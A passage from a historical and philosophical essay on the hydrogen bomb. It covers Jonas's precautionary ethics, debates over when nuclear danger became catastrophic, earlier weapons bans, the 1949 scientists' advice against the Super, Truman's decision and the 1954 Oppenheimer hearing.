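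Jaspers also wanted people to be more afraid, hoping that an "enlightened fear" would shake them out of their complacency and make them act. But fear does not reliably lead to restraint. Krepon writes that some Americans feared the bomb, others feared being at a disadvantage without it, and both camps used fear to win support. He quotes a writer on ethics who remarked in 1953 that people used the consequences of fission to justify both McCarthyism and pacifism. Churchill took the opposite view to Jaspers. According to Hansard, he told the Commons in March 1955 that panic would not necessarily make for peace, and that he had asked the BBC not to broadcast discussions of the hydrogen bomb, a request the BBC accepted.

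### Jonas and the worse prognosis

Hans Jonas, a German-Jewish philosopher who taught in New York, tried to turn the argument into a general rule. He began by observing that older ethics had not needed one. His 1973 essay *Technology and Responsibility* recalls a chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that praises human cunning. Man ploughs the earth and nets the sea without exhausting either, because his inroads into nature are too superficial to upset its balance. Jonas argued that earlier moral systems took for granted that the human condition was fixed. They held people responsible for what they did to their neighbours and assumed that the world would survive without human care.

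Modern technology, not only weapons, ended that assumption. In a section of *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) headed "Prevalence of the Bad over the Good Prognosis", Jonas argued that when experts disagree about a technology that might destroy humanity or change it beyond recognition, decision-makers should give more weight to the forecast of disaster than to the forecast of benefit. Nielsen-Sikora's *Ist das „Prinzip Verantwortung“ noch aktuell?* (2015) states the rule as *in dubio pro malo*, "when in doubt, for the bad", and connects it with irreversible processes.

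Jonas defended the rule by comparing technology with evolution. Natural selection works in small steps and can tolerate many errors, while technology takes large steps quickly and may leave people no chance to correct their errors. He also thought that people may gamble with their own property, and sometimes with other people's interests, but that nobody has the right to risk the existence of mankind. Like Anders, he made fear a duty. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, argues that Jonas was making a stronger claim than that fear for future generations is fitting, useful or a sign of good character.

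The obvious objection is that the rule forbids too much. People can imagine almost any invention or experiment ending the world, from a new vaccine to a radio signal sent to the stars. If a conceivable disaster were enough to forbid something, almost nothing new would be allowed. A strict reading of Jonas would have forbidden even the first nuclear test, because of fears that it might ignite the atmosphere, a danger that turned out not to exist.

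The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more damaging version of the objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He attacked strong forms of the precautionary principle, the policy of acting against a serious danger before its existence is certain. Sunstein pointed out that holding back carries risks too, so a rule against taking serious risks forbids every option, including doing nothing. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, calls it generally accepted that Jonas laid the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle.

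For a government deciding whether to build the hydrogen bomb, the worst result of going ahead was an arms race that ended in annihilation. The worst result of holding back was that a hostile power would have the weapon alone, which Churchill thought would give that power "indisputable world domination". Jaspers took the second danger as seriously as the first. He refused to accept totalitarian rule to avoid nuclear war, because he thought life without freedom was not worth preserving. Anyone who agrees with him faces two worst prognoses, and Jonas's rule gives no way to choose between them.

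Jonas accepted that a statesman may risk everything to avert a supreme evil, but never to gain a supreme good. He thought most technical progress did not justify such a risk, because it only improved lives that were already tolerable. This distinction is a good argument against reckless attempts to improve human nature, but a weak one against the hydrogen bomb, because the governments that built it claimed to be averting a supreme evil.

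Later philosophers have narrowed the rule. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner proposed acting on the worst case only when the danger is realistic, nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the alternatives to caution might have unacceptable outcomes, and those who hold back lose little that they care about. These conditions rule out most of the far-fetched examples. The real disagreement about the hydrogen bomb was over the last condition, since people disagreed about how much a country would lose by going without it. Lilienthal thought it would lose very little, while Churchill thought it would lose a great deal. No rule about prognoses could settle whether the Soviet Union would have held back as well, because that was a question about Soviet politics.

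Jonas's rule also makes warnings hard to test. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his remark that people make a prophecy of doom in order to avert it, so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists if things turn out well. This defence is fair to people whose warnings worked, but people whose warnings had no basis can use it too, and we can't tell the two apart from a peaceful outcome. Enforcement is another worry, because Jonas thought that perhaps only a benign tyranny could impose the sacrifices he considered necessary. Dinneen reads those passages as a further use of fear, meant to make people change willingly while they still can. Even on that reading, restraint has political drawbacks, which a comparison of good and bad forecasts can easily leave out.

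### The case for the hydrogen bomb as the turning point

Churchill's "immense gulf" speech of March 1955 is the best-known statement that the break came with the hydrogen bomb. According to Hansard, he dated the change to 17 February 1954 rather than to the American test of November 1952. On that February day, Sterling Cole, the chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, changed what politicians knew about the weapon by giving the first comprehensive public account of it.

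Churchill argued that no defence against the hydrogen bomb was complete, and that even twenty such bombs could devastate wide regions. Fallout would poison food and animals far beyond the blast, so many who survived the explosions might starve. Above all, distance no longer gave safety. Crowded countries such as Britain had always been vulnerable to bombing, while the Soviet Union could rely on its vast territory and scattered population, but the hydrogen bomb made continents almost as vulnerable as islands. This is the strongest argument for a break in the 1950s, because societies can learn from a disaster only if some people are outside it.

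Other politicians had reached similar conclusions a year earlier. In April 1954 Clement Attlee, the leader of the opposition, told the Commons that a single blow could now destroy a city of several million people (Hansard, 1954). He said the hydrogen bomb had seemed far off during his time as prime minister, which ended in 1951. Nearly thirty years later McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, still called the destructive potential of thermonuclear weapons "genuinely different" in The New York Review of Books. He thought the 1952 test had renewed and intensified the terror that followed Hiroshima, especially among those closest to the wartime project.

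Churchill's testimony needs some care because he was defending a British hydrogen bomb, which gave him good reason to stress that the atomic bomb was no longer enough. He also found the change reassuring. "The worse things get the better," he said, because two sides that could each inflict mortal injury would both avoid war. He admitted that this reasoning did not cover lunatics, or a dictator in the mood of Hitler in his last bunker. That exception keeps the yearly risk above zero, so the chance of a single terminal event still accumulates over time.

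Through most of the 1950s, Hans Morgenthau, one of the most influential American theorists of international politics, thought nuclear weapons differed from conventional weapons only in degree, and he supported building the hydrogen bomb. Bousquet relates that Morgenthau reversed his view around 1961, probably under the influence of Jaspers's book. He then wrote that nuclear war would deprive death of its meaning, since no one would be left to remember a sacrifice. The hydrogen bomb had existed for almost a decade by then, so its power alone had not persuaded him.

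### The case for Hiroshima

Many people thought the decisive change had already happened in 1945, and some said so before the bomb was dropped. On 25 April 1945 the American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, warned Truman in a memorandum that "modern civilization might be completely destroyed". Two days after Hiroshima, the French writer Albert Camus wrote in an editorial that mankind had to choose between collective suicide and the intelligent use of science. In October the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre wrote that humanity now possessed its own death and would have to consent every day to living. In *What the Atomic Bomb Revealed*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg writes that his father, an American theoretical physicist who had declined an invitation to Los Alamos, said "So this is the end of history" when he heard the news on the radio.

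The editor Norman Cousins anticipated Anders by a decade. In an editorial of 18 August 1945, quoted at length in Arms Control Wonk's *Modern Man is Obsolete* (2017), he described gaps "between cosmic gadgets and human wisdom" and between intellect and conscience. He wanted world government and a public that saw the full extent of the danger. Most of what later writers said about the hydrogen bomb was therefore in print within weeks of the fission bomb. Anders dated the new age from Hiroshima, although he gave one essay a title about the hydrogen bomb.

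These writers were describing a future danger. In August 1945 the United States had used both the bombs it had ready, and no one could have ended civilisation with what remained. Stimson warned of what would "eventually" happen. Bousquet observes that the suicide of the species Camus and Sartre foresaw became conceivable only with the thousandfold increase in power from thermonuclear weapons and the large, roughly equal arsenals of the mid-1960s. In his account, the philosophers cared about the threshold humanity had crossed in principle.

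Research on smoke complicates this dating. By 1950 the United States had about 300 fission bombs, three times as many as in the modelled war between India and Pakistan. If the higher soot estimates are right, worldwide harm therefore became possible between Hiroshima and the first hydrogen bomb, and no scientist or politician noticed. If the lower estimates are right, it became possible only with the much larger arsenals that came later. Either way, the physical danger grew over years as the number of weapons and flammable targets increased, and a single date marks at most when some group of people understood it.

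### Doubts that there was a break

The bombing of Tokyo is the simplest evidence against a break in 1945. On the night of 9 to 10 March, nearly 300 American bombers dropped incendiaries on the city, burning about 16 square miles and killing about 100,000 people. The burned area was more than three times the area destroyed at Hiroshima, and the death toll was comparable. The United States was able and willing to destroy a city before it had an atomic bomb.

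The comparison shows that the mass killing of civilians had begun before the fission bomb. The bomb reduced the effort required, since one aircraft could now do what had taken hundreds. A single ten-megaton hydrogen bomb, however, could devastate some twenty times the area burned in Tokyo, and no air force could have done that in one night with incendiaries. Tokyo therefore weakens the claim for 1945 but leaves the claim for the 1950s mostly intact.

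John Mueller, an American political scientist, doubts that either the atomic or the hydrogen bomb changed much. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) he argued that the great powers would have avoided another world war without them, because they remembered the last one, the victors were largely content with its results, and a long conventional war was frightening enough. He compared nuclear and conventional war to jumps from a fiftieth floor and a fifth. The first is worse, but hardly anyone who is reasonably satisfied with life would choose either. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010) he added that officials and experts had exaggerated the effects of single bombs, the likelihood of nuclear terrorism and the danger of proliferation, and that policies based on these fears, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq, had done great harm.

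Mueller's comparison explains why leaders in 1960 may not have needed hydrogen bombs to make them cautious, but it does not rule out that a mistake would have been worse with them, which is the concern behind the catastrophe claim. Governments that remembered the First World War still made mistakes that led to the Second, and the world recovered from both. Even a low yearly risk adds up. If Mueller's reasons brought the yearly chance of a terminal war down to one in a thousand, the chance of one within a century would still be nearly 10 per cent. His warning about the harm fear can do is harder to dismiss, and it agrees with Sunstein's point that precautions can themselves do damage.

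In *Being Nuclear* (2012), a study of uranium mining in Africa, the historian Gabrielle Hecht argues that whether a place, material or job counts as nuclear depends on politics as well as physics. She cites a 1995 US government report that listed no nuclear activities in Niger, Gabon or Namibia, although they supplied more than a fifth of the uranium for power plants in Europe, the United States and Japan. Where officials treated uranium mines as ordinary mines, miners often got little radiation monitoring or protection, and their illnesses did not enter the records as nuclear harm.

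Hecht's argument does not change the physics of an explosion, since a bomb burns a city whatever officials call it. But it does suggest that the idea of a great break with the past was itself harmful. People who thought of nuclear danger as a sudden end of the world paid less attention to slow harm among workers far away, even though societies can correct that kind of harm.

### Bans on weapons before 1945

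Governments agreed to restrain some weapons in advance even before the nuclear age, which suggests that they can do so without the threat of catastrophe. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, they adopted three declarations about particular weapons. One banned bullets that expand in the body, another banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, and the third banned, for five years, dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods.

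Armies have largely kept to the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, though nobody thought those bullets could end civilisation. The other two bans, on attacks from balloons and on gas projectiles, covered weapons that hardly existed. The delegates were trying to prevent harm before it happened, four years before the first aeroplane flight, but they did not succeed for long. The balloon ban expired, and several great powers refused to sign its renewal in 1907. In April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. German officials could claim to have respected the wording of 1899, because cylinders are not projectiles. All the main armies were soon using gas.

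The Geneva Protocol of 1925 came after that experience, and in this respect it resembles the boiler laws. It prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but not their manufacture, and many governments reserved the right to reply in kind. Italy had ratified it but still used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. But in the Second World War, Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all held large stocks of gas and did not use them against one another in battle. Germany even had nerve agents that its enemies lacked.

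Historians give several reasons for this restraint. Gas was awkward in a war of movement, many officers disliked it, armies were badly prepared for it, and each government expected retaliation against its own cities. The exceptions suggest that retaliation mattered a great deal, since the legal ban was the same for everyone but restraint held mainly where the intended victims could strike back. Japan used gas against Chinese troops, who could not answer in kind, as Italy had done in Ethiopia. Outside battle, the German state murdered Jews and other prisoners with gas in its extermination camps on an enormous scale.

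The record of gas therefore shows that governments can leave an available weapon unused even when it does not threaten the end of mankind. Between the wars, however, many Europeans expected bombers to destroy whole cities with gas and explosives within days, and by the autumn of 1938 the British government had handed out tens of millions of gas masks. Gas could not have caused such a catastrophe, but governments acted on the fear, and it may have encouraged their restraint.

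The greatest difference between gas and the hydrogen bomb is that each failure to restrain gas left governments in place to respond, though it killed or injured many thousands of people. After Ypres, diplomats had ten years to write a better rule. After Iraq used gas on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s, they negotiated a convention that banned production and stockpiles as well as use. Large stocks on both sides and a shared fear of retaliation kept gas off the main battlefields of the Second World War. Nuclear powers came to rely on much the same arrangement, but with thermonuclear arsenals a single general failure might leave nobody to negotiate a better one.

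## The scientists who advised against building it, 1949 to 1954

Governments rewrote the rules on gas after armies had used it. The General Advisory Committee had a chance to act earlier on the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, when nobody yet knew how to make one, its members advised the government not to try. President Truman overruled them three months later. In 1954 Oppenheimer, the committee's former chairman, lost his security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the bomb was one of the charges.

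### The report of 30 October 1949

The Soviet fission test of August 1949 came sooner than most officials in Washington had expected. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an effort on the Super as large as the wartime bomb project. The commission asked its advisers whether the United States would use a Super if it had one, and whether such a weapon would be worth two, five or fifty of the existing bombs.

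Eight of the nine advisers met in Washington over the last weekend of October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden. The eight were Oppenheimer; the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi; the chemist James Conant, who was president of Harvard; Lee DuBridge, the president of the California Institute of Technology; the metallurgist Cyril Smith; and two men from industry, Hartley Rowe and Oliver Buckley. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told them that the weapon's chief value would be "psychological".

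The General Advisory Committee began its report by asking for more nuclear weapons. Its members were not satisfied with the production of fissionable material and did not want the commission to reject new plants merely because they were expensive. They recommended a greater effort on tactical weapons, which are nuclear weapons for the battlefield, and strongly favoured the "booster", a fission bomb with a little fusion fuel to increase its yield. They opposed one weapon, the Super, and had no general programme of disarmament. Conant, the Super's firmest opponent, also wanted larger conventional forces in Europe and feared that a giant bomb would give Western governments an excuse not to pay for them.

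No member was willing to endorse a high-priority programme to develop the Super. All eight hoped its development could be avoided, did not want the United States to take the initiative, and thought it wrong "at the present moment" to commit the country to an all-out effort. They asked the government to release enough information for a public statement explaining how much the weapon would destroy and making clear that it had no known or foreseen nonmilitary use.

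The committee gave the Super better than even odds of working and still advised against building it, which matters for judging its members' motives. If they had wanted to stop the project by any means, they could have called it impossible, and few people in Washington could have contradicted them.

Technical doubts did play a part. The design needed an uncertain amount of tritium, which reactors could make only by making less plutonium for fission bombs. In December DuBridge estimated that each Super would use the fissionable material of four fission bombs, and that its tritium would take the reactor time needed for another four. Thirty fission bombs would do as much damage as one Super to any realistic target. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per square mile destroyed.

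### The two opinions attached to the report

The eight men disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the weapon, so they attached two opinions. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build it. They argued that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". They believed the only reason to have such a bomb was to devastate a vast area at one blow, so anyone who used it would be deciding to slaughter civilians. They warned that because its explosive power had no upper limit, it might become "a weapon of genocide".

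The six thought the military advantage was small. They argued that if the Soviet Union attacked with a Super, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of fission bombs. They also thought an American programme would not discourage the Russians from starting their own. But by holding back, the United States could provide "by example some limitations on the totality of war". This argument weighs harm against benefit and depends on the factual claim that fission bombs were enough to deter or answer an attack.

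Fermi and Rabi relied less on such weighing. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and said its effects went far beyond any military objective and resembled a great natural disaster. They thought its use could not be justified by any ethics that gives each human being a certain dignity, "even if he happens to be a resident of an enemy country". They also said a war won with it would leave hatreds that lasted for generations.

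Fermi and Rabi used the harsher moral language, but their renunciation was less firm. They proposed that the United States invite other nations to join it in a pledge not to develop the weapon. Galison and Bernstein see a gap in their reasoning. A conditional renunciation implies that the United States would need the bomb if the Soviet Union built one, yet Fermi and Rabi also wrote that fission bombs would suffice for retaliation even then. Fermi and Rabi called it wrong to "initiate" such a programme, and a possible answer, which they did not spell out, is that a country responding to a rival's programme is not initiating one.

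The majority's wording was also inconsistent. Its signatories, who had written the whole report in one weekend, said that a super bomb "should never be produced", but in the next sentence they made the objection temporary by writing that mankind would be better off without a demonstration "until the present climate of world opinion changes".

A deeper difficulty was that every member had accepted fission bombs, and most had helped make them. During the discussion Buckley said he saw no moral difference between a certain amount of destruction and a multiple of it. Conant replied that there are grades of morality. DuBridge later made the same point by asking why the country should make its moral position worse if it was already bad. This reasonably answers the charge of inconsistency, but it does not establish the yield at which a weapon becomes unacceptable.

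### How the scientists changed their minds

The main participants' positions shifted over the period, though Edward Teller's shifted least. Later accounts often describe two fixed camps, one led by Oppenheimer and Conant and the other by Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the director of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. Galison and Bernstein say this picture comes from relying too much on the transcript of the 1954 hearing. The table shows the positions of four participants other than Teller over time.

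| | During the war | September 1945 | 1947 to September 1949 | End of October 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | For development after the war | Against | Uneasily for a slow programme | Against |
| Fermi | For | Against | For, and pressed for work to resume | Against, if other nations also renounce it |
| Conant | For research, with misgivings | – | Uneasily for a slow programme | Against, and led the opposition |
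| Lawrence | For | Against | Took little interest | For, and campaigned for it |

During the war, the physicists expected the fission bomb to be fairly simple, and many found fusion more interesting. None of the physicists at Los Alamos recorded moral doubts about a fusion bomb. In June 1945 Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, the scientific panel advising the secretary of war, recommended work on thermonuclear weapons.

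After Hiroshima the same four reversed their position. Compton said in September 1945 that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the human disaster the weapon would cause. Galison and Bernstein think the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the fission bomb's power real to the physicists. Many of them also hoped for an international agreement on atomic energy.

That hope faded at the end of 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a plan for control. Within weeks Fermi was urging the Atomic Energy Commission to take up the Super again, and Oppenheimer and Conant went along without enthusiasm. But by Teller's count, only three senior physicists worked on the Super between 1947 and 1949, for a total of less than a year.

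After the Soviet test, Lawrence was convinced that the United States had to race, while Conant thought it should avoid a race. Oppenheimer changed position most abruptly. On 21 October he wrote to Conant that "it would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", although he saw dangers in relying on it. Nine days later he signed the majority opinion. Fermi and Rabi changed position almost as quickly. On the Saturday of the meeting, Rabi expected the government to go ahead, and Fermi said that the weapon had to be explored and that exploring it would leave open whether to use it.

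Conant's influence explains part of this. He had told Oppenheimer that the government would build the Super "over my dead body". Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, believed that without Conant the committee might well have favoured it. Oppenheimer suggested in 1957 that going along with Conant had been a mistake. McGeorge Bundy, who later became Oppenheimer's friend, gives a less flattering explanation in The New York Review of Books. He suspects that the lobbying of Teller, Lawrence and Strauss so disgusted Oppenheimer that he adopted a sweeping opposition that was logically weak and had little political appeal.

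The proposal had also changed. The committee had approved slow research that did not interfere with other work, but Strauss and his allies now wanted a crash programme. One could support the research and still oppose the crash programme, but the majority went further and rejected the weapon altogether. A Pentagon official complained that the committee had discovered its objections only when someone proposed to speed up the work.

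These reversals followed political events more closely than scientific ones. Between 1945 and 1949 physicists learned little that changed how terrible the Super would be, but their estimate of the Soviet Union and of the chances for an agreement changed. Their advice against the weapon was sincere, but they were never likely to stand by it if the Cold War seriously worsened.

The same history helps to explain why this debate came before the weapon existed, while most of the argument over the fission bomb came after Nagasaki. During the war, the scientists believed they were racing Hitler. By 1949 they had seen what a nuclear weapon did to a city, the country was at peace, and difficulty igniting the fuel had delayed the Super for seven years. They also had a standing committee to advise on such matters. Both the initial push for the Super and the resistance to it came from scientists. Galison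 and Bernstein add that no large industry had an interest in the weapon and that even the armed forces did not press hard for it at first.

### The case for building it

Supporters of the Super compared two possible mistakes. If the United States built the bomb and turned out not to need it, the country would have wasted money and sped up an arms race that had already begun. If it held back and the Soviet Union did not, Stalin alone would have the most powerful weapon in the world. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that this would be "intolerable". They also argued that American restraint would not stop anyone else. They estimated that finding out whether the weapon worked would cost 100 to 200 million dollars, which the country could easily afford.

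Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, started from nearly the same odds as the committee, a better than 50–50 chance of success, but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that the Soviets could build the weapon and that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give it up on moral grounds. After talking to Oppenheimer, Secretary of State Dean Acheson raised a similar objection, asking how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example". According to Bundy, neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for expecting the Russians to follow an American lead.

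Some supporters of the Super wanted to negotiate first. In a memorandum to Truman, Lilienthal (1949) reported that the commission had split three to two against the Super. The two in the minority, Strauss and Gordon Dean, proposed secret talks with Moscow on controlling all weapons of mass destruction, and development only if the talks failed. Dean thought that a public renunciation might give the Soviet Union a monopoly and would shake Western Europe's confidence.

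Senator Brien McMahon, the chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, attacked the moral argument. In *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*, he told Truman that the choice was one of the gravest any American president had faced. He saw no moral difference between one big explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. If a Super could scorch 1,000 square miles, he wrote, 143 fission bombs could destroy an equal area. He also compared the deaths at Hiroshima with those from the fire raids on Hamburg and Tokyo.

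McMahon's comparison makes the Super look no worse than the existing arsenal, which was hard for the committee to answer because its members had just asked for more fission bombs. But the comparison also supports their view that the Super was unnecessary. If 143 fission bombs could replace a Super, a country with a few hundred of them could retaliate without one.

Teller had a more general argument about the duty of scientists. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if the weapon was possible, it was "out of our powers to prevent it", and that international control would be more stable if people knew the full extent of the danger. In 1950 he wrote that scientists should find out how the laws of nature work and how they can serve human purposes, but that the American people and their representatives should decide whether to build or use a hydrogen bomb. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los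 Alamos, compared the work to studying cancer, which nobody wants to catch but doctors have to understand.

That division of labour is sensible in many fields, but it suited the Super badly because only a full test could show whether the weapon worked. The bomb would already exist by the time scientists had finished their part and the public was deciding what to do with it.

Later evidence supports the committee on the military question. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, compared the tests on both sides, and his article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* describes the committee's advice as basically correct. In Bundy's summary of York's findings, the Americans could have done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still had time to catch up, protected meanwhile by a far larger stock of fission bombs. Bundy accepts this on technical grounds,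 but he argues that a president who had renounced the weapon and then had to announce a Soviet breakthrough would have suffered enormous political damage. York also confirmed in 1988 that the Soviet thermonuclear programme had begun by 1949, so an American example of restraint would have come after the Soviets had started.

### Seven minutes with Truman

Very few people took part in this debate. Even the existence of the question was secret, and well-placed officials lacked basic facts. George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, did not know how many fission bombs his country had. A senator mentioned the Super on television on 1 November, but no newspaper followed it up for almost three weeks. Truman then forbade officials and scientific advisers to discuss it publicly.

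On 19 November Truman appointed Acheson, Lilienthal and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson to advise him. Johnson and Lilienthal disagreed so bitterly that after their first meeting, on 22 December, Acheson negotiated with each separately. Meanwhile Johnson passed the Joint Chiefs' paper to Truman, who by 19 January had told the State Department that it made good sense. Truman wanted a quick decision because more of the story was appearing in the press.

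The three met for the second and last time on 31 January 1950 and agreed to recommend going ahead, though Lilienthal did so with great reluctance. They took their two-page recommendation to the White House at once. Lilienthal began to explain his misgivings, but Truman cut him short. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, the president asked, "Can the Russians do it?" All three nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman did not read the supporting analysis.

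In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) told the public only that the commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Lilienthal had suggested the word "continue". In a letter to Lilienthal the same day (*Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*), Truman (1950) ordered the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible and to release no further official information without his approval.

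The decision formally covered only a test of feasibility. The day after the announcement, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and attended a 1946 conference on the Super, had spied for the Soviet Union. On 10 March Truman secretly ordered preparations for production, before anyone had a design that worked.

The committee's advice on scientific and technical questions had almost always been decisive. This time, Galison and Bernstein doubt that the scientists on either side were decisive. They think Truman's and Acheson's values, and the political pressure on both men, may have determined the result. Oppenheimer seems to have reached the same view. He gave up a plan to appeal to the president in person after his unsuccessful talk with Acheson.

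The opponents were also poor at politics. They went home after their meeting and respected the secrecy rules, while Strauss, Teller and Lawrence visited senators and generals. Rabi later complained that the other side had broken the rules by lobbying. Galison and Bernstein reply that Lawrence and Teller, who did not sit on the official committee, had to find other ways to be heard, and that Oppenheimer lobbied as well.

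Many opponents believed that secrecy had defeated them. Opinion polls only partly support this belief. Around the time of the announcement, 73 per cent of Americans approved of trying to build the bomb and 18 per cent did not. But about half wanted the government to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first, and by March that share had risen to 68 per cent, although most people expected the attempt to fail. An open debate might have forced Truman to try negotiation, but there is little sign that it would have led to the unconditional renunciation the committee's majority wanted.

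### Public dissent and the return to the laboratories

When Lilienthal brought the news to the committee, he found the meeting "like a funeral party", especially after he told its members that they still could not speak publicly. Scientists outside the government were freer to do so. In early February twelve physicists, including Hans Bethe, asked the United States to declare that it would never use the hydrogen bomb first. On 12 February Bethe, Oppenheimer, Lilienthal and Albert Einstein appeared together on Eleanor Roosevelt's television programme. Truman watched it and said that the country needed men of great intellect but had to balance them with other kinds of people.

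In April 1950, Bethe argued that a war fought with hydrogen bombs would destroy liberty as well as lives, because the survivors would be struggling for food and shelter. He made this point in reply to the usual argument for the bomb, that it is better to lose one's life than one's liberty, which he accepted as a principle. He also argued that America's quarrel with the Soviet Union was mainly about methods, such as labour camps and the suppression of free speech, so America would defeat its own cause if it killed millions of Russians to defend human dignity. The only valid reason he could find for having the bomb was to keep the Soviet Union from using one.

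Robert Bacher, a former Atomic Energy commissioner, distrusted a purely moral case against the hydrogen bomb. In *The Hydrogen Bomb*, Bacher (1950) called it a comfortable position and asked where it would stop, since fission bombs also kill on a vast scale. He preferred to compare numbers of bombs. Ten fission bombs would do roughly as much useful damage to a great city as one hydrogen bomb, and two fission bombs would paralyse it. With a thousand improved fission bombs, he thought, commanders would struggle to find targets for the last hundred. He worried more about submarines that could cut the supply line to Europe.

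Bacher also complained that citizens could not check any of this. The size of the stockpile was secret, and as late as the spring of 1949 even the members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had not known it. He thought that people who left such questions to a small, unrepresentative group had gone a long way towards authoritarian government. Because of the secrecy, he had to ask his own readers to suppose a stockpile of a thousand bombs, "just to take a round number".

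Some scientists opposed the weapon in the only way they still could, by refusing to work on it. In February 1950 Bethe told Bradbury that developing it was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security", but that he might reconsider if war broke out. Richard Feynman turned down repeated invitations. Oppenheimer stayed neutral when Los Alamos tried to recruit young theorists at his institute in Princeton, and Bradbury believed that the lack of enthusiasm among such men was keeping others away.

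The refusals did not last. The Korean War began in June 1950, and Bethe started work on the project that summer. In his 1954 essay *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, Bethe (1982) explained that he had hoped to prove the weapon impossible, which would have made both countries safer. For several months this looked realistic. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found that Teller's 1946 calculations were wrong and that the design would need an enormous amount of tritium. Fermi had also joined the project, and his further work with Ulam suggested that the reaction would die out.

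In the spring of 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different design, and the hope disappeared. Oppenheimer later called the new idea "technically sweet". He said that when scientists see such a thing they go ahead with it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. Bethe quotes testimony that the committee would never have opposed the Super in 1949 if this design had been proposed. If the testimony is accurate, it damages the moral case, because the objection to a weapon that was evil in any light depended partly on its being clumsy and expensive. The testimony may also have been shaped by the hearing, where the witnesses were trying to save Oppenheimer's career.

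The opposition probably did not delay the bomb by much. Teller testified that with Oppenheimer's moral support after 1945, the country could have had it about four years earlier. Bethe disagreed, arguing that the weapon needed much better fission bombs and faster computers than existed before 1951, and that more work on the old design would have led nowhere. In defending Oppenheimer, he stressed that the new design came from an unpredictable insight by Teller and Ulam. Teller, who wanted to show that the country had lost time, played down his own discovery as the natural result of earlier work.

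### The hearing of 1954

By 1952 several supporters of the Super wanted Oppenheimer off the committee. The chemists Harold Urey, Kenneth Pitzer and Wendell Latimer wrote to Truman against his reappointment. Pitzer told the Federal Bureau of Investigation that Oppenheimer might be disloyal. Teller told the Bureau that he did not doubt Oppenheimer's loyalty but hoped to see him removed. Truman let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge run out that summer.

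Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in July 1953. In November William Borden, who had been McMahon's aide, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet agent, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The hearing opened in April 1954 and also examined his left-wing associations before the war. The witnesses divided largely as they had over the Super in 1949. All eight who testified against him had supported it, though several other supporters, including Bradbury, spoke in his defence.

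Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints part of Oppenheimer's cross-examination by Roger Robb, the hearing board's lawyer. Oppenheimer said that the committee had never meant its opposition to be permanent. Robb then read out the statement that a super bomb "should never be produced", and Oppenheimer conceded that this opposed the whole programme, not only a crash effort. Oppenheimer had also testified that he did not know Seaborg's opinion before the 1949 meeting. Robb produced a letter, dated two weeks before that meeting, in which Seaborg wrote that he deplored the prospect of a great effort on the weapon but could not conclude that the country should not make it. Oppenheimer admitted that that testimony had been untrue.

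Teller said, "I would like to see the vital interests of this country in hands which ..." Many physicists never forgave him. At the end of June the commission voted four to one to withhold Oppenheimer's clearance. Henry Smyth, who had voted against the Super in 1949, dissented. The majority based its ruling on Oppenheimer's character and associations and did not cite his advice on the bomb. In 2022 the US Department of Energy vacated the decision, citing a flawed process.

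The hearing board's opinion had gone further than the commission's ruling. The board's chairman, Gordon Gray, dismissed the hydrogen bomb charge as irrelevant, but held that anyone who advised on such questions must be genuinely convinced that the country needed "the strongest possible offensive capabilities". Oppenheimer's opponents had already outvoted him, and the weapon he had advised against had exploded in the Pacific, so the standard would affect later advisers. A scientist who met it could say that a weapon would not work or would cost too much, but not that the country would be safer without it. Bundy observes that President Eisenhower would also have failed to meet Gray's standard.

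## Whether a ban on thermonuclear tests was possible before 1952

Fermi and Rabi proposed an international pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb, and they thought the United States could probably detect violations from a distance. Most of the argument between 1949 and Oppenheimer's security hearing considered only whether the United States should build the bomb or give it up alone. The board at that hearing expected advisers to want the strongest possible weapons.

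### A ban without inspectors

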